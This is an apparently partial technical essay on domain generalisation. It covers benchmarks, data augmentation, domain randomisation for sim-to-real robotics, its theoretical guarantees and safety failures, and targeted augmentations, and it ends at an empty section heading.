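# Data augmentation, meta-learning and ensembles for domain generalisation, and where each fails

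## The problem of an unseen domain and three early answers

Domain generalisation is the problem, in machine learning, of training a model on data from several known domains so that it works on a domain it has never seen. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution over inputs and labels, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. People usually trust a trained model because they expect future data to resemble the training data, but outside the laboratory it often doesn't. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early demonstration by Torralba and Efros, in which a classifier recognised people with 99.6% accuracy on the image collection it was trained on but only 11.8% on another.

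Three approaches to this problem were in use before invariant risk minimisation appeared in 2019. Data augmentation adds artificial variation to the training data, meta-learning simulates the shift during training, and ensembles combine submodels trained on separate domains. Each makes a different assumption about how the unseen domain will relate to the known ones.

### The formal problem

Ordinary supervised learning starts from a single unknown distribution $P$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, and the quantity to minimise is the risk of a predictor $f$, meaning its expected loss on a fresh example:

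$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute that expectation without knowing $P$, so practitioners minimise the average loss over the training examples instead. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model. The average converges to the true risk as the number of examples grows, but Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that this helps only if the test data also come from $P$.

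In domain generalisation there are $M$ source domains with distributions $P^1, \dots, P^M$, a labelled dataset from each, and a target domain with a distribution $P^T$ that differs from all of them. The risk to minimise is the one on the target:

$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^T}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The training algorithm gets no example from $P^T$, labelled or unlabelled. ERM carries over as the baseline. It pools the source data and minimises the average loss over all of them,

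$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\big(f(x^i_j), y^i_j\big),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples from domain $i$. (This version gives every domain equal weight; a common variant gives every example equal weight, so that large domains count for more.)

Without a further assumption the problem can't be solved, because $P^T$ could be any distribution. *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) treats the domains themselves as random draws from a distribution over distributions, and seeks a predictor with low average risk on the next draw. Its bound on the gap between performance on the sources and performance on new domains has two terms. One shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows. The other shrinks only as the number of domains grows, in proportion to one over the square root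 of that number. If each hospital is a domain, reducing the second term requires more hospitals, however many slides each one contributes.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott were motivated by flow cytometry, which measures physical and chemical properties of individual blood cells. A pathologist separates the relevant type, such as lymphocytes, by drawing boundaries on a series of plots. Patients differ for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is a domain. They trained on data from ten patients and tested on 25 others. Their method misclassified 2.29% of cells, compared with 2.32% for simply pooling the ten patients' data, so pooling was already hard to beat in the first paper on the problem.

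Along with the cell to classify, their predictor also received the new patient's whole unlabelled sample and could adjust its decision to that sample. Later definitions removed this small advantage. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) calls this design marginal transfer learning and places it between strict domain generalisation and domain adaptation.

Domain adaptation is the easier problem in which some target data, usually unlabelled, are available during training:

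| Setting | Available in training | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Labelled data from one domain | New examples from the same domain |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data and some target data, usually unlabelled | That target domain |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from several source domains | A domain absent from training |

Adaptation must be repeated for each new target domain. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, observed that a laboratory would have to do this for every new patient, even though time is short. For some targets, the data needed for adaptation can't be collected in advance, since no one can photograph every street in every kind of weather before a car drives down it.

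### Three ways a target can differ

The simplest case is a change in the appearance of the inputs. Camelyon17 is a dataset of 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, but what counts as tumour is the same everywhere. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. The commonly used version of Camelyon17 comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In its experiments, plain ERM reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on a new hospital.

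That 23-point drop is hard to interpret, because accuracy on the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs, and the comparison does not rule out that the new hospital's slides are simply harder. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 94.7% for plain ERM on the same dataset with a different experimental set-up. The size of the drop therefore depends a good deal on the details of training, and a method that closes the gap on Camelyon17 may be closing one that a different baseline would not have had.

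A target can also lie outside the range that the sources cover. *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* (Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues, 2015) introduced Rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with each angle as a domain. When the paper held out an angle in the middle, a classifier on top of a standard autoencoder (a network that learns features by reconstructing its input) scored between 82% and 93%. It scored about 74% when the held-out angle was 0 or 75 degrees, which required the model to extrapolate.

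Better networks and more data shrink the difference but don't remove it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that plain ERM gets about 99% accuracy on each of the middle angles, 95.6% on 0 degrees and 96.7% on 75 degrees, so the error rate at the ends is still more than three times the error rate in between.

The hardest case is a change in the relation between a feature and the label. Colored MNIST colours its digits red or green so that colour strongly predicts the label in training, then reverses the correlation in the test domain. The shapes of the digits are as informative as before, but a model that learned to rely on colour now makes errors. Colour here is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the source domains but not in the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe Colored MNIST as the only one of their seven datasets in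 which the domain affects the true mapping from image to label.

Ye and colleagues turned part of this distinction into a measurement. Take a feature $z$ that does not itself determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane, and let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. They define

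$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

The first, diversity shift, measures how much of the data has features found in only the training set or only the test set. The second, correlation shift, measures how much the labels attached to shared features differ between the two sets, with a square-root weight that keeps rare features from dominating. Both lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues estimate them by training a network to tell training examples from test examples, then comparing how the features it has learned are distributed in each set.

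Most of the measured datasets are dominated by one kind of shift. PACS (described below) and Camelyon17 fall under diversity shift, and Colored MNIST falls under correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses these terms and treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. Under the definition of diversity shift, hidden angles of 30 and 75 degrees are equally new, but models cope with them quite differently on the rotated digits, which is a reason to keep "outside the range" as a separate category.

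### Testing on a hidden domain

Real benchmarks mix these shifts. iWildCam, another WILDS dataset, contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps (motion- or heat-activated cameras left in the wild), labelled with 182 animal species. Lighting, camera angle, background and vegetation vary between traps, and so does how often each species appears. Koh and colleagues score models by macro F1, which accounts for missed animals and false alarms in each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. ERM scored 47.0 on cameras it had trained on and 31.0 on new ones. This comparison is cleaner than the one on Camelyon17 because they split a large number of cameras at random, so the new cameras should be about as difficult as the old.

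PACS, the standard small benchmark, contains 9,991 images of seven categories (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) in four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) built it for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because earlier benchmarks contained only photographs and had become too easy. A deep network fine-tuned on the pooled sources roughly matched or beat purpose-built methods on those benchmarks.

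Experimenters usually test on PACS by leaving one domain out. They train on three styles, test on the fourth without adaptation, repeat this until each style has been held out, and average the four scores. The scores can differ widely, which the average doesn't show. With plain ERM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 97.8% when photos were held out, 88.1% for art paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. Photos are probably easy because the network saw many of them in pretraining. If so, they are hardly an unseen domain.

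Other datasets come with a fixed split. Camelyon17 and iWildCam reserve particular hospitals and cameras for testing, and rotating the domains of Colored MNIST would remove the reversal it was designed to test. Under any scheme, the target must stay hidden during both training and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Choosing hyperparameters with target data, known as oracle selection, lets information about the target influence the model.

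### What each route assumes

Without target data, an algorithm can only transfer what it assumes the source and target domains share. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) groups existing methods into the same three approaches. Each approach relies on different assumptions.

Augmentation assumes that the target domain resembles some variation that people can generate. If hospitals differ mainly in the colour of their stains, then randomly recolouring the training slides should cover a new hospital, even one whose stain is unlike any in the sources. This is the only approach that can reach well outside the range of the source data, because it adds knowledge that the data don't contain. In Rotated MNIST, for example, randomly rotating the training digits would largely solve the benchmark, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz prohibit it there. They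 allow augmentation on natural datasets and expect it to help most where it approximates the real differences between domains, which someone has to know or guess.

Meta-learning assumes that the shift to the target resembles the shifts among the sources, so no one has to describe it in advance. At each step the algorithm splits the source domains into a meta-train group and a meta-test group, and favours updates that improve the model on both, so that learning from some domains also helps on the others. If sketches are the unseen target in PACS, the algorithm can train on the shift from photos and paintings to cartoons, but sketches are more abstract than any of these three sources, and three domains allow only a few different splits.

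Per-domain ensembles assume that a target example resembles a blend of the sources. They train a submodel for each source domain and combine the predictions at test time, often giving more weight to the domains that the example most resembles. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) reviews a related bound on target error, which depends partly on the distance between the target's inputs and the nearest weighted mixture of the source distributions. A target can lie between the sources without being a mixture of them. For example, a mixture of digits rotated by 15 degrees and digits rotated by 45 degrees contains no digits at 30 degrees. For an ensemble to work at 30 degrees, the submodels' combined predictions have to be accurate on inputs that no mixture of the source datasets contains.

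All three routes were in use by 2018, the year of the papers that Li, Shen and colleagues cite for randomised training images, meta-learning across domains and combining domain-specific models. The search for invariance is older. In 2013, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, who coined the name "domain generalisation" according to Zhou and colleagues, proposed transforming the inputs so that their distributions match as closely as possible across domains while preserving information about the label. They assumed that the relation between input and label is stable, or at least varies smoothly with the distribution of the inputs. A cue whose relation to the label reverses between domains can break that assumption. Invariant learning, which invariant risk minimisation made prominent in 2019, instead restricts a model to features whose relation to the label is the same in every source domain.

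## Randomising the simulator so that reality looks like one more variation

Learning by trial and error in the real world can take a robot millions of attempts, some of them dangerous, and a vision system needs images labelled by hand. A simulator is fast and cheap, and it supplies an exact label for every image. But a model trained in simulation often fails on real hardware, because no simulator matches the world in every detail. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. Transferring a model across it is a domain generalisation problem in which each setting of the simulator is a source domain and the real world is the unseen target.

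Domain randomisation varies a simulator's settings at random instead of trying to make the simulator accurate. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* because matching a simulator to a physical system is slow and error-prone, and even a well-matched simulator leaves out effects such as slack in the gears, parts that bend or wear out, and moving fluids. If the settings vary over a wide enough range, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

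Let $\xi$ be one setting of the simulator, $P_\xi$ the distribution of data it produces, and $\nu$ the distribution from which the engineer draws settings. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_\xi}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Randomising the simulator is ERM with as many source domains as the computer has time to generate. The bound of Blanchard, Lee and Scott improves as the number of domains grows, but it covers only new domains drawn from the same distribution $\nu$ as the source domains. The real world is not drawn from $\nu$, so the method works only if the engineer varied the right features of the simulator widely enough.

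### Finding objects on a real table

Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate a geometric object on a table from a single webcam image. They generated the training images with a crude, fast renderer and changed the scene at random in every image:

| Aspect | Random variation |
|---|---|
| Textures | A flat colour, a gradient or a checker pattern on every surface, including the robot |
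| Lights | Number, position, direction and the shininess they produce |
| Camera | Position within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, angle by up to 0.1 radians, field of view by up to 5% |
| Distractors | Between 0 and 10 other objects on the table |
| Noise | Type and amount of random noise in the image |

Random textures stop the network from using colour as a shortcut for finding objects. If a cube is pink in one image and has green checks in the next, the network has to rely on its shape and size, which stay the same. The textures don't need to look realistic for this to work. Editing the objects and backgrounds in real images rests on the same reasoning.

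Tobin and colleagues tested on 480 webcam images of eight shapes, 60 per shape. For each shape, the object stood alone in 20 images, had distractors around it in another 20, and in the last 20 another object also partly hid it. Nobody controlled the lighting, and tape and wires were in view. The paper reports an average error of about 1.5 cm or less, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. The error was several times larger on real images, so reality was not quite one more variation. Some cases were worse than average, such as the partly hidden tetrahedron, with a mean error of 3.2 cm and a spread of 5.8 cm. The team tried six combinations of learning rate and batch size in each experiment and reported the best network. If they chose it by its error on the real images, this was a mild form of oracle selection.

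The detectors were still accurate enough to be useful. Using two of the most reliable ones, a robot arm picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts in increasingly cluttered scenes. With another detector, trained to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, the robot picked out the can from among other groceries in 9 of 10 attempts.

To find out which variations mattered, the team removed them one at a time. The errors on real images, in centimetres, were:

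| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Without distractors in training, the detector was almost as good as before on a bare table but four times worse on a cluttered one. Varying the textures and lights did not prepare it for clutter. In a separate experiment with 10,000 training images, accuracy fell substantially with fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, 1,000 images did about as well as 10,000, so new textures helped more than new arrangements of the objects.

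Training produced robustness only to the kinds of things that had varied in it. That robustness extended to new examples of each kind, as the groceries show, which is why the method can work.

The team had guessed that the network would need pretraining on real photographs, but with enough simulated images, a network that started from random weights did nearly as well as a pretrained one. Pretraining helped mostly when there were few simulated images.

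### Randomising the physics

A robot that touches things also has to cope with friction, weight and delay. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised these quantities for an arm that pushes a puck to a target on a table. They used reinforcement learning, in which a policy (a rule for choosing actions from observations) improves by trial and error so as to collect more reward. At the start of each simulated attempt they drew a new set of physical parameters $\mu$ from a distribution $\rho$, and they trained the policy $\pi$ to maximise

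$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ in one attempt, and $r$ is the reward at each step.

The team randomised 95 parameters over wide ranges. The mass of each arm segment varied from a quarter to four times its default, the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. The delay between actions and the sensor noise also varied. The team did little to calibrate the simulator, and the same commands moved the real and simulated joints along clearly different paths.

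| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory, randomisation | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Last 8 states and actions as input, randomisation | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Learned memory, randomisation | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The memoryless policy failed every attempt without randomisation and succeeded in two thirds of its attempts with it. Memory also seems to have helped, though there were few trials. The two policies that scored best in simulation were four points apart there but 19 points apart on the real arm, so simulated scores were a poor guide to how much the policies would differ in reality.

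Peng and colleagues then trained policies, each with one quantity held fixed. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed segment masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Removing sensor noise had the largest effect, whereas image noise had made almost no difference to Tobin's detectors. It would have been hard to predict both results when choosing what to randomise.

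The arm also handled a change that had not been simulated directly. When the experimenters attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, the success rate was 91%, about the same as before. The packet lowered the friction and altered the puck's contact with the table, but the policy's training covered a fiftyfold range of friction and had presumably included similar conditions.

### Widening the ranges automatically

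Setting dozens of ranges by hand is laborious. When OpenAI's robotics team earlier taught a robot hand to turn a block, they alternated between adjusting the randomisation and testing on the real hand, which is a form of oracle selection.

To reduce the manual work, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomisation. Each parameter $\lambda_i$ has a uniform distribution between a lower bound $\phi_i^L$ and an upper bound $\phi_i^H$. For the control policy, both bounds start at a value calibrated on the physical robot, so training begins in a single environment. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

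1. Pick a parameter at random, set it to one of its two bounds, and draw all the others from their current ranges.
2. Run the policy in that environment and record how well it does.
3. After enough runs at that bound, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the bound outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the bound inwards.

The width of the whole distribution over $d$ parameters is its entropy per dimension,

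$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big),$$

which rises as the ranges widen. The policy always trains on problems near the edge of what it can do. The engineers still decide which parameters exist, but no longer how far each should vary.

The team used this method to train a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An existing program worked out the sequence of moves, so the hard part was sensing the cube and turning its faces without dropping it. Training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. OpenAI reported in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) that the hand could handle disturbances absent from training, such as a prod from a stuffed giraffe. It also reported that the hand solved the cube only 60% of the time after scrambles that took 15 face rotations to undo, and 20% of the time after the hardest scrambles,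 which took 26.

The simulator's accuracy still mattered despite such broad randomisation. Akkaya and colleagues found that the simulated hand's fingers bent differently from the real hand's. They added tendons and pulleys to the model and recalibrated it, which improved performance significantly.

Randomising over a wider range can also make a policy worse. A policy that has to work for both a very light and a very heavy box may learn movements that suit neither. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) describes this as trading optimality for robustness, with too much randomisation producing an over-cautious policy. Some settings may make the task impossible. In the paper's toy example, a cart has to balance on a slope, and beyond a certain angle its motor is too weak to counter gravity.

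Their method, called DORAEMON, treats the choice of ranges as a constrained optimisation problem. Let $\nu_\phi$ be the distribution of simulator settings and $\mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi)$ the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ succeeds on a setting drawn from it. The method solves

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi)\ge\alpha.$$

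The method makes the settings as varied as possible while the policy still succeeds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the time (one half in the experiments). The distribution can change only slightly at each update. To predict the success rate under a slightly wider distribution, the method reweights attempts the policy has already made, so it needs no separate tests at the bounds.

Tiboni and colleagues compared methods on a real robot arm pushing a box with an unknown centre of mass. They randomised 17 parameters and made 30 real attempts per method, counting an attempt as a success if the box ended within 3 cm of the target.

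| Training | Success in the widest simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed, very wide ranges | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR, an earlier method for fitting the ranges | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

Very wide fixed ranges did worse than no randomisation. All ten policies trained that way failed to learn any meaningful behaviour, rather than just becoming too cautious. The ranking of the adaptive methods is less certain. The 13-point lead over LSDR amounts to 18 successes against 14, and Tiboni and colleagues ran the comparison to test their own method. They suspect that automatic domain randomisation did badly because it widens one bound at a time and so learns little from each attempt. OpenAI had used far more computing power, which may have hidden this weakness.

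### When can it match the best real policy?

Training on an average over simulators has worked on a few robots, and *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which it produces a good policy for one particular world. The paper models the simulator as a set $\mathcal{U}$ of Markov decision processes. Each has states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of every next state given the current state and action. The processes differ only in these transition probabilities. One of them, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is the real world, but the learner doesn't know which.

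A task lasts $H$ steps. Let $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}}$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in process $\mathcal{M}$, and $V^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ the reward of the best policy for that process. The gap to the real optimum is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^*_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}.$$

Each step gives at most one unit of reward, so the gap can't exceed $H$. A bound on the gap is therefore useful only if it grows more slowly than $H$, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer.

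Only a policy with memory can achieve this in general. Suppose $\mathcal{U}$ contains two vehicles, one with normal steering and one with left and right swapped. A policy that sees only the current position has to use the same commands in both, so it keeps making mistakes in at least one. A policy with memory can use its first turn to identify the vehicle and steer correctly from then on. Akkaya and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their robot hand. Its network was too small to memorise a solution for every environment, so they expected it to learn a way of adapting during use.

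The guarantee is easy to prove when $\mathcal{U}$ has a finite number $M$ of members. Suppose some policy with memory has a gap of at most $C$ in every member. Domain randomisation, if training succeeds perfectly, finds the policy with the highest average reward across $\mathcal{U}$, so that policy's average gap is also at most $C$. Its $M$ gaps therefore add up to at most $MC$. None of them can be negative, so each one, including the gap in the real world, is at most $MC$.

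It remains to show that such a policy exists. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in the outcome of some action, the policy can try the informative actions, rule out the simulators that don't fit, and then act optimally. In this case Chen and colleagues prove that the gap grows only as a power of $\log H$. If some simulators are nearly indistinguishable, the policy has to keep exploring as it works, and the bound becomes

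$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) = O\big(D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}\big).$$

They also prove that for every policy there is a set of simulators on which it loses on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, so no policy could improve much on the dependence on $H$.

$D$ is an upper limit on the expected time needed to get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. Without such a limit, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$. The condition rules out irreversible mistakes, which would make it unsafe for a policy to learn by experiment. Many robots don't meet this condition, such as a hand that can't pick up its cube after dropping it.

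Real simulators have continuous parameters and so infinitely many settings. For these, Chen and colleagues require that settings close to the real one give the trained policy similar rewards. Their bound is then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) = O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H\log(H\mathcal{N})}}{\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)} + L\epsilon\right),$$

where $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure the complexity of the simulator family, $L$ says how quickly the reward changes between neighbouring settings, and $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$ is the probability of drawing a setting within distance $\epsilon$ of the real one.

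Wider ranges weaken the bound, because a smaller share of training settings resemble the real world and the probability in the denominator shrinks. If a setting had to fall within the right tenth of the range for each of 20 independent parameters, that probability would be $10^{-20}$, and the bound would exceed $H$ for any realistic task. Peng's arm worked even with 95 parameters, probably because many of them made little difference or because one policy could handle a wide range of values. The theorem proves that domain randomisation can succeed, but it doesn't predict how well a given robot will do.

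### Close simulators and an unsafe policy

Everything above assumes that the real world is a member of $\mathcal{U}$. If the simulator has no model of slack in the gears, no choice of friction or mass will reproduce it. Akkaya and colleagues modelled the effects they knew about, motor slack and delay, and randomised those as well. They also added disturbances generated by random neural networks, hoping that a policy that withstood these would withstand the unknown effects too. They could not check whether the disturbances resembled the real effects.

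*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which a small mismatch between simulator and reality is harmful, for tasks with a safety limit. In such a task, a policy has to maximise its reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget $d$. The cost might count collisions, for example. Later rewards and costs count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

Their example has three states. The policy starts in $s_0$ and chooses action $a_1$ or $a_2$, after which it lands in $s_1$ or $s_2$ and stays there for ever. Every step in $s_1$ brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and every other step brings neither. In all the simulators, $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and $a_2$ does so with probability $\tfrac12$. In the real world, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$. Since staying in $s_1$ costs $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total, the authors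 set the budget at

$$d = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac12+\varepsilon\Big).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the budget is 4.95 and the numbers are as follows:

| Action | Chance of $s_1$ in simulators | Cost in simulators | Chance of $s_1$ in reality | Cost in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.55 | 4.95 | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| $a_2$ | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.55 | 4.95 |

In simulation, $a_1$ earns more and stays exactly within the budget, so a policy trained with domain randomisation takes it. In reality, $a_1$ exceeds the budget, and the only safe policy is always to take $a_2$. This failure occurs for any $0 < \varepsilon \le 1/4$, so it can occur however close the simulators are to reality. Changing how often each simulator appears in training doesn't help, because they all have the same error in the same direction.

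The example doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because its real world lies outside the set of simulators and its states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are impossible to leave. The excess cost equals $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.45 here, so it is small when the mismatch is small. But the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ grows with the length of the task. It is 9 here and 99 at $\gamma=0.99$, where an error of one percentage point in a transition adds about one unit of cost. A policy that maximises reward tends to use up its entire safety budget, and then any optimistic error in the simulator puts it over the limit.

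Tests on real robots suggest this is a practical problem. As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. On both machines, policies from ordinary domain randomisation broke the safety limit by a wide margin, even when they had met it in simulation.

Their remedy adds a safety margin where the simulators disagree. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the method samples the next state from several simulators and computes the variance $v(s,a)$ of the results. It then trains with the inflated cost

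$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Policies trained this way stayed within the limit on both robots, in five trials with the car and ten with the legged robot. They didn't pay much for it. The legged robot's performance was comparable to that of ordinary domain randomisation, and the car did better than before, because the more cautious policy drove more slowly and stopped overshooting its target.

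The method's safety proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch, which nobody can measure without real data. The variance is only a stand-in for that effect, and it can fail if all the simulators share an error and therefore agree with each other. As and colleagues exclude complete agreement by assuming that the predictions always have some minimum spread. They also assume that reality is not far from the average simulator.

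### Fitting the ranges to real data

Many laboratories and companies already have recordings of the real system. Offline domain randomisation uses them to choose the distribution of simulator settings before training starts, without new trials on the robot. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) object that uniform ranges make no use of these recordings, and that in Chen's bounds the penalty for leaving them out grows steeply with the number of candidate simulators.

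The recordings consist of transitions $(s,a,s')$, each giving a state, the action taken and the state that followed. The method usually assumes that the settings $\xi$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and picks the values that make the recordings most probable:

$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_{(s,a,s')}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

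A policy then trains on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the amount of recorded data grows, $\mu$ converges to the true settings and $\Sigma$ to zero. The main conditions are that the real system is one of the simulators, that its behaviour depends continuously on the settings, and that the recordings are informative enough to identify the true values.

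With unlimited data, the randomisation disappears and the method produces a single calibrated simulator, an approach that Tobin and colleagues had found slow and error-prone. When data is limited, some randomisation remains to cover what the recordings leave uncertain. Fickinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which policies trained this way transferred better than policies trained on hand-tuned uniform ranges.

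Because it uses data from the target, this method is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation, and a new robot or a new floor may need new recordings. The boundary isn't sharp, since Tobin and colleagues placed their simulated camera roughly where the real one stood, and Akkaya and colleagues started from measurements of the real hand. An engineer deploying one robot has little reason not to use its data, but broad randomisation ranges may be the only option when a policy has to work on machines and in places that don't exist yet.

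The fitted distribution also depends on what the robot did while recording. If the arm never pushed the box, many settings with different box weights will fit the recordings equally well. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the estimate then converges to this set of settings, but they can't bound the set's size. If no setting reproduces the real system, the estimate converges to the best-fitting distribution, and more data won't supply the physics that the simulator lacks.

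## Editing objects and backgrounds in real data

A program can edit a real photograph, such as one from a wildlife camera, although it can't change the settings and render the scene again as it could in a simulator. If a mask marks which pixels belong to an object, the program can move the object, resize it, give it a new texture, copy it into another image, or replace the background behind it. The label stays the same, so each edit yields another training example with almost no extra work.

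Each edit also breaks the link between the label and some cue. Moving objects stops a model from relying on their position, and resizing them stops it from relying on their size. New textures leave shape as the main cue, as in the simulated scenes of Tobin and colleagues. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey of methods for labelling every pixel of an image, describes a method that warps objects and their outlines in small regions so that the network also depends less on exact shape.

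A short calculation explains the effect. Suppose a linear model predicts a number $y$ as $a^\top x + b\,x'$, where $x'$ is a feature that the augmentation has replaced with a random draw of mean zero. The draw is independent of both $x$ and $y$, so the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-a^\top x-b\,x')^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-a^\top x)^2\big]+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x').$$

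A nonzero weight $b$ only adds error, so training drives $b$ to zero. The model then stops using the feature, even if it was useful, so the value of this kind of augmentation depends on which features it removes.

### Four kinds of feature

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, sort features by whether they predict the label across all domains taken together, and by whether they vary from domain to domain. The camera traps of iWildCam give an example of each:

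| Feature | Predicts the label | Varies by domain | Example | Randomised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{\text{obj}}$ | Yes | No | The animal | None of the three |
| $x_{\text{noise}}$ | No | No | Which way the animal faces | Generic augmentation |
| $x_{\text{d:robust}}$ | Yes | Yes | The habitat | Domain-invariant augmentation |
| $x_{\text{d:spu}}$ | No | Yes | Two trees or three in the background | Domain-invariant and targeted augmentation |

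Generic augmentations, such as flipping an image, are borrowed from ordinary training and mostly leave the differences between domains unchanged. Domain-invariant augmentations randomise everything that varies between domains. Targeted augmentations randomise a domain's spurious features and keep those that remain predictive in other domains.

The last two are separated because the habitat can help identify the animal. Animals in these photographs are often blurred, distant or half hidden, and then it helps to know that the camera is in a Kenyan savanna, because wild elephants live in Kenya but not in Guatemala, for example. Earlier work usually assumed that only features that are stable across domains, like the animal itself, matter for the prediction.

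A spurious feature can predict the label in training because there are few training domains. If only one camera in the dataset films a savanna and it has three trees in view, the trees predict savanna animals as well as the grass does. More photographs from the same camera would not remove this coincidence.

### How much error each augmentation leaves

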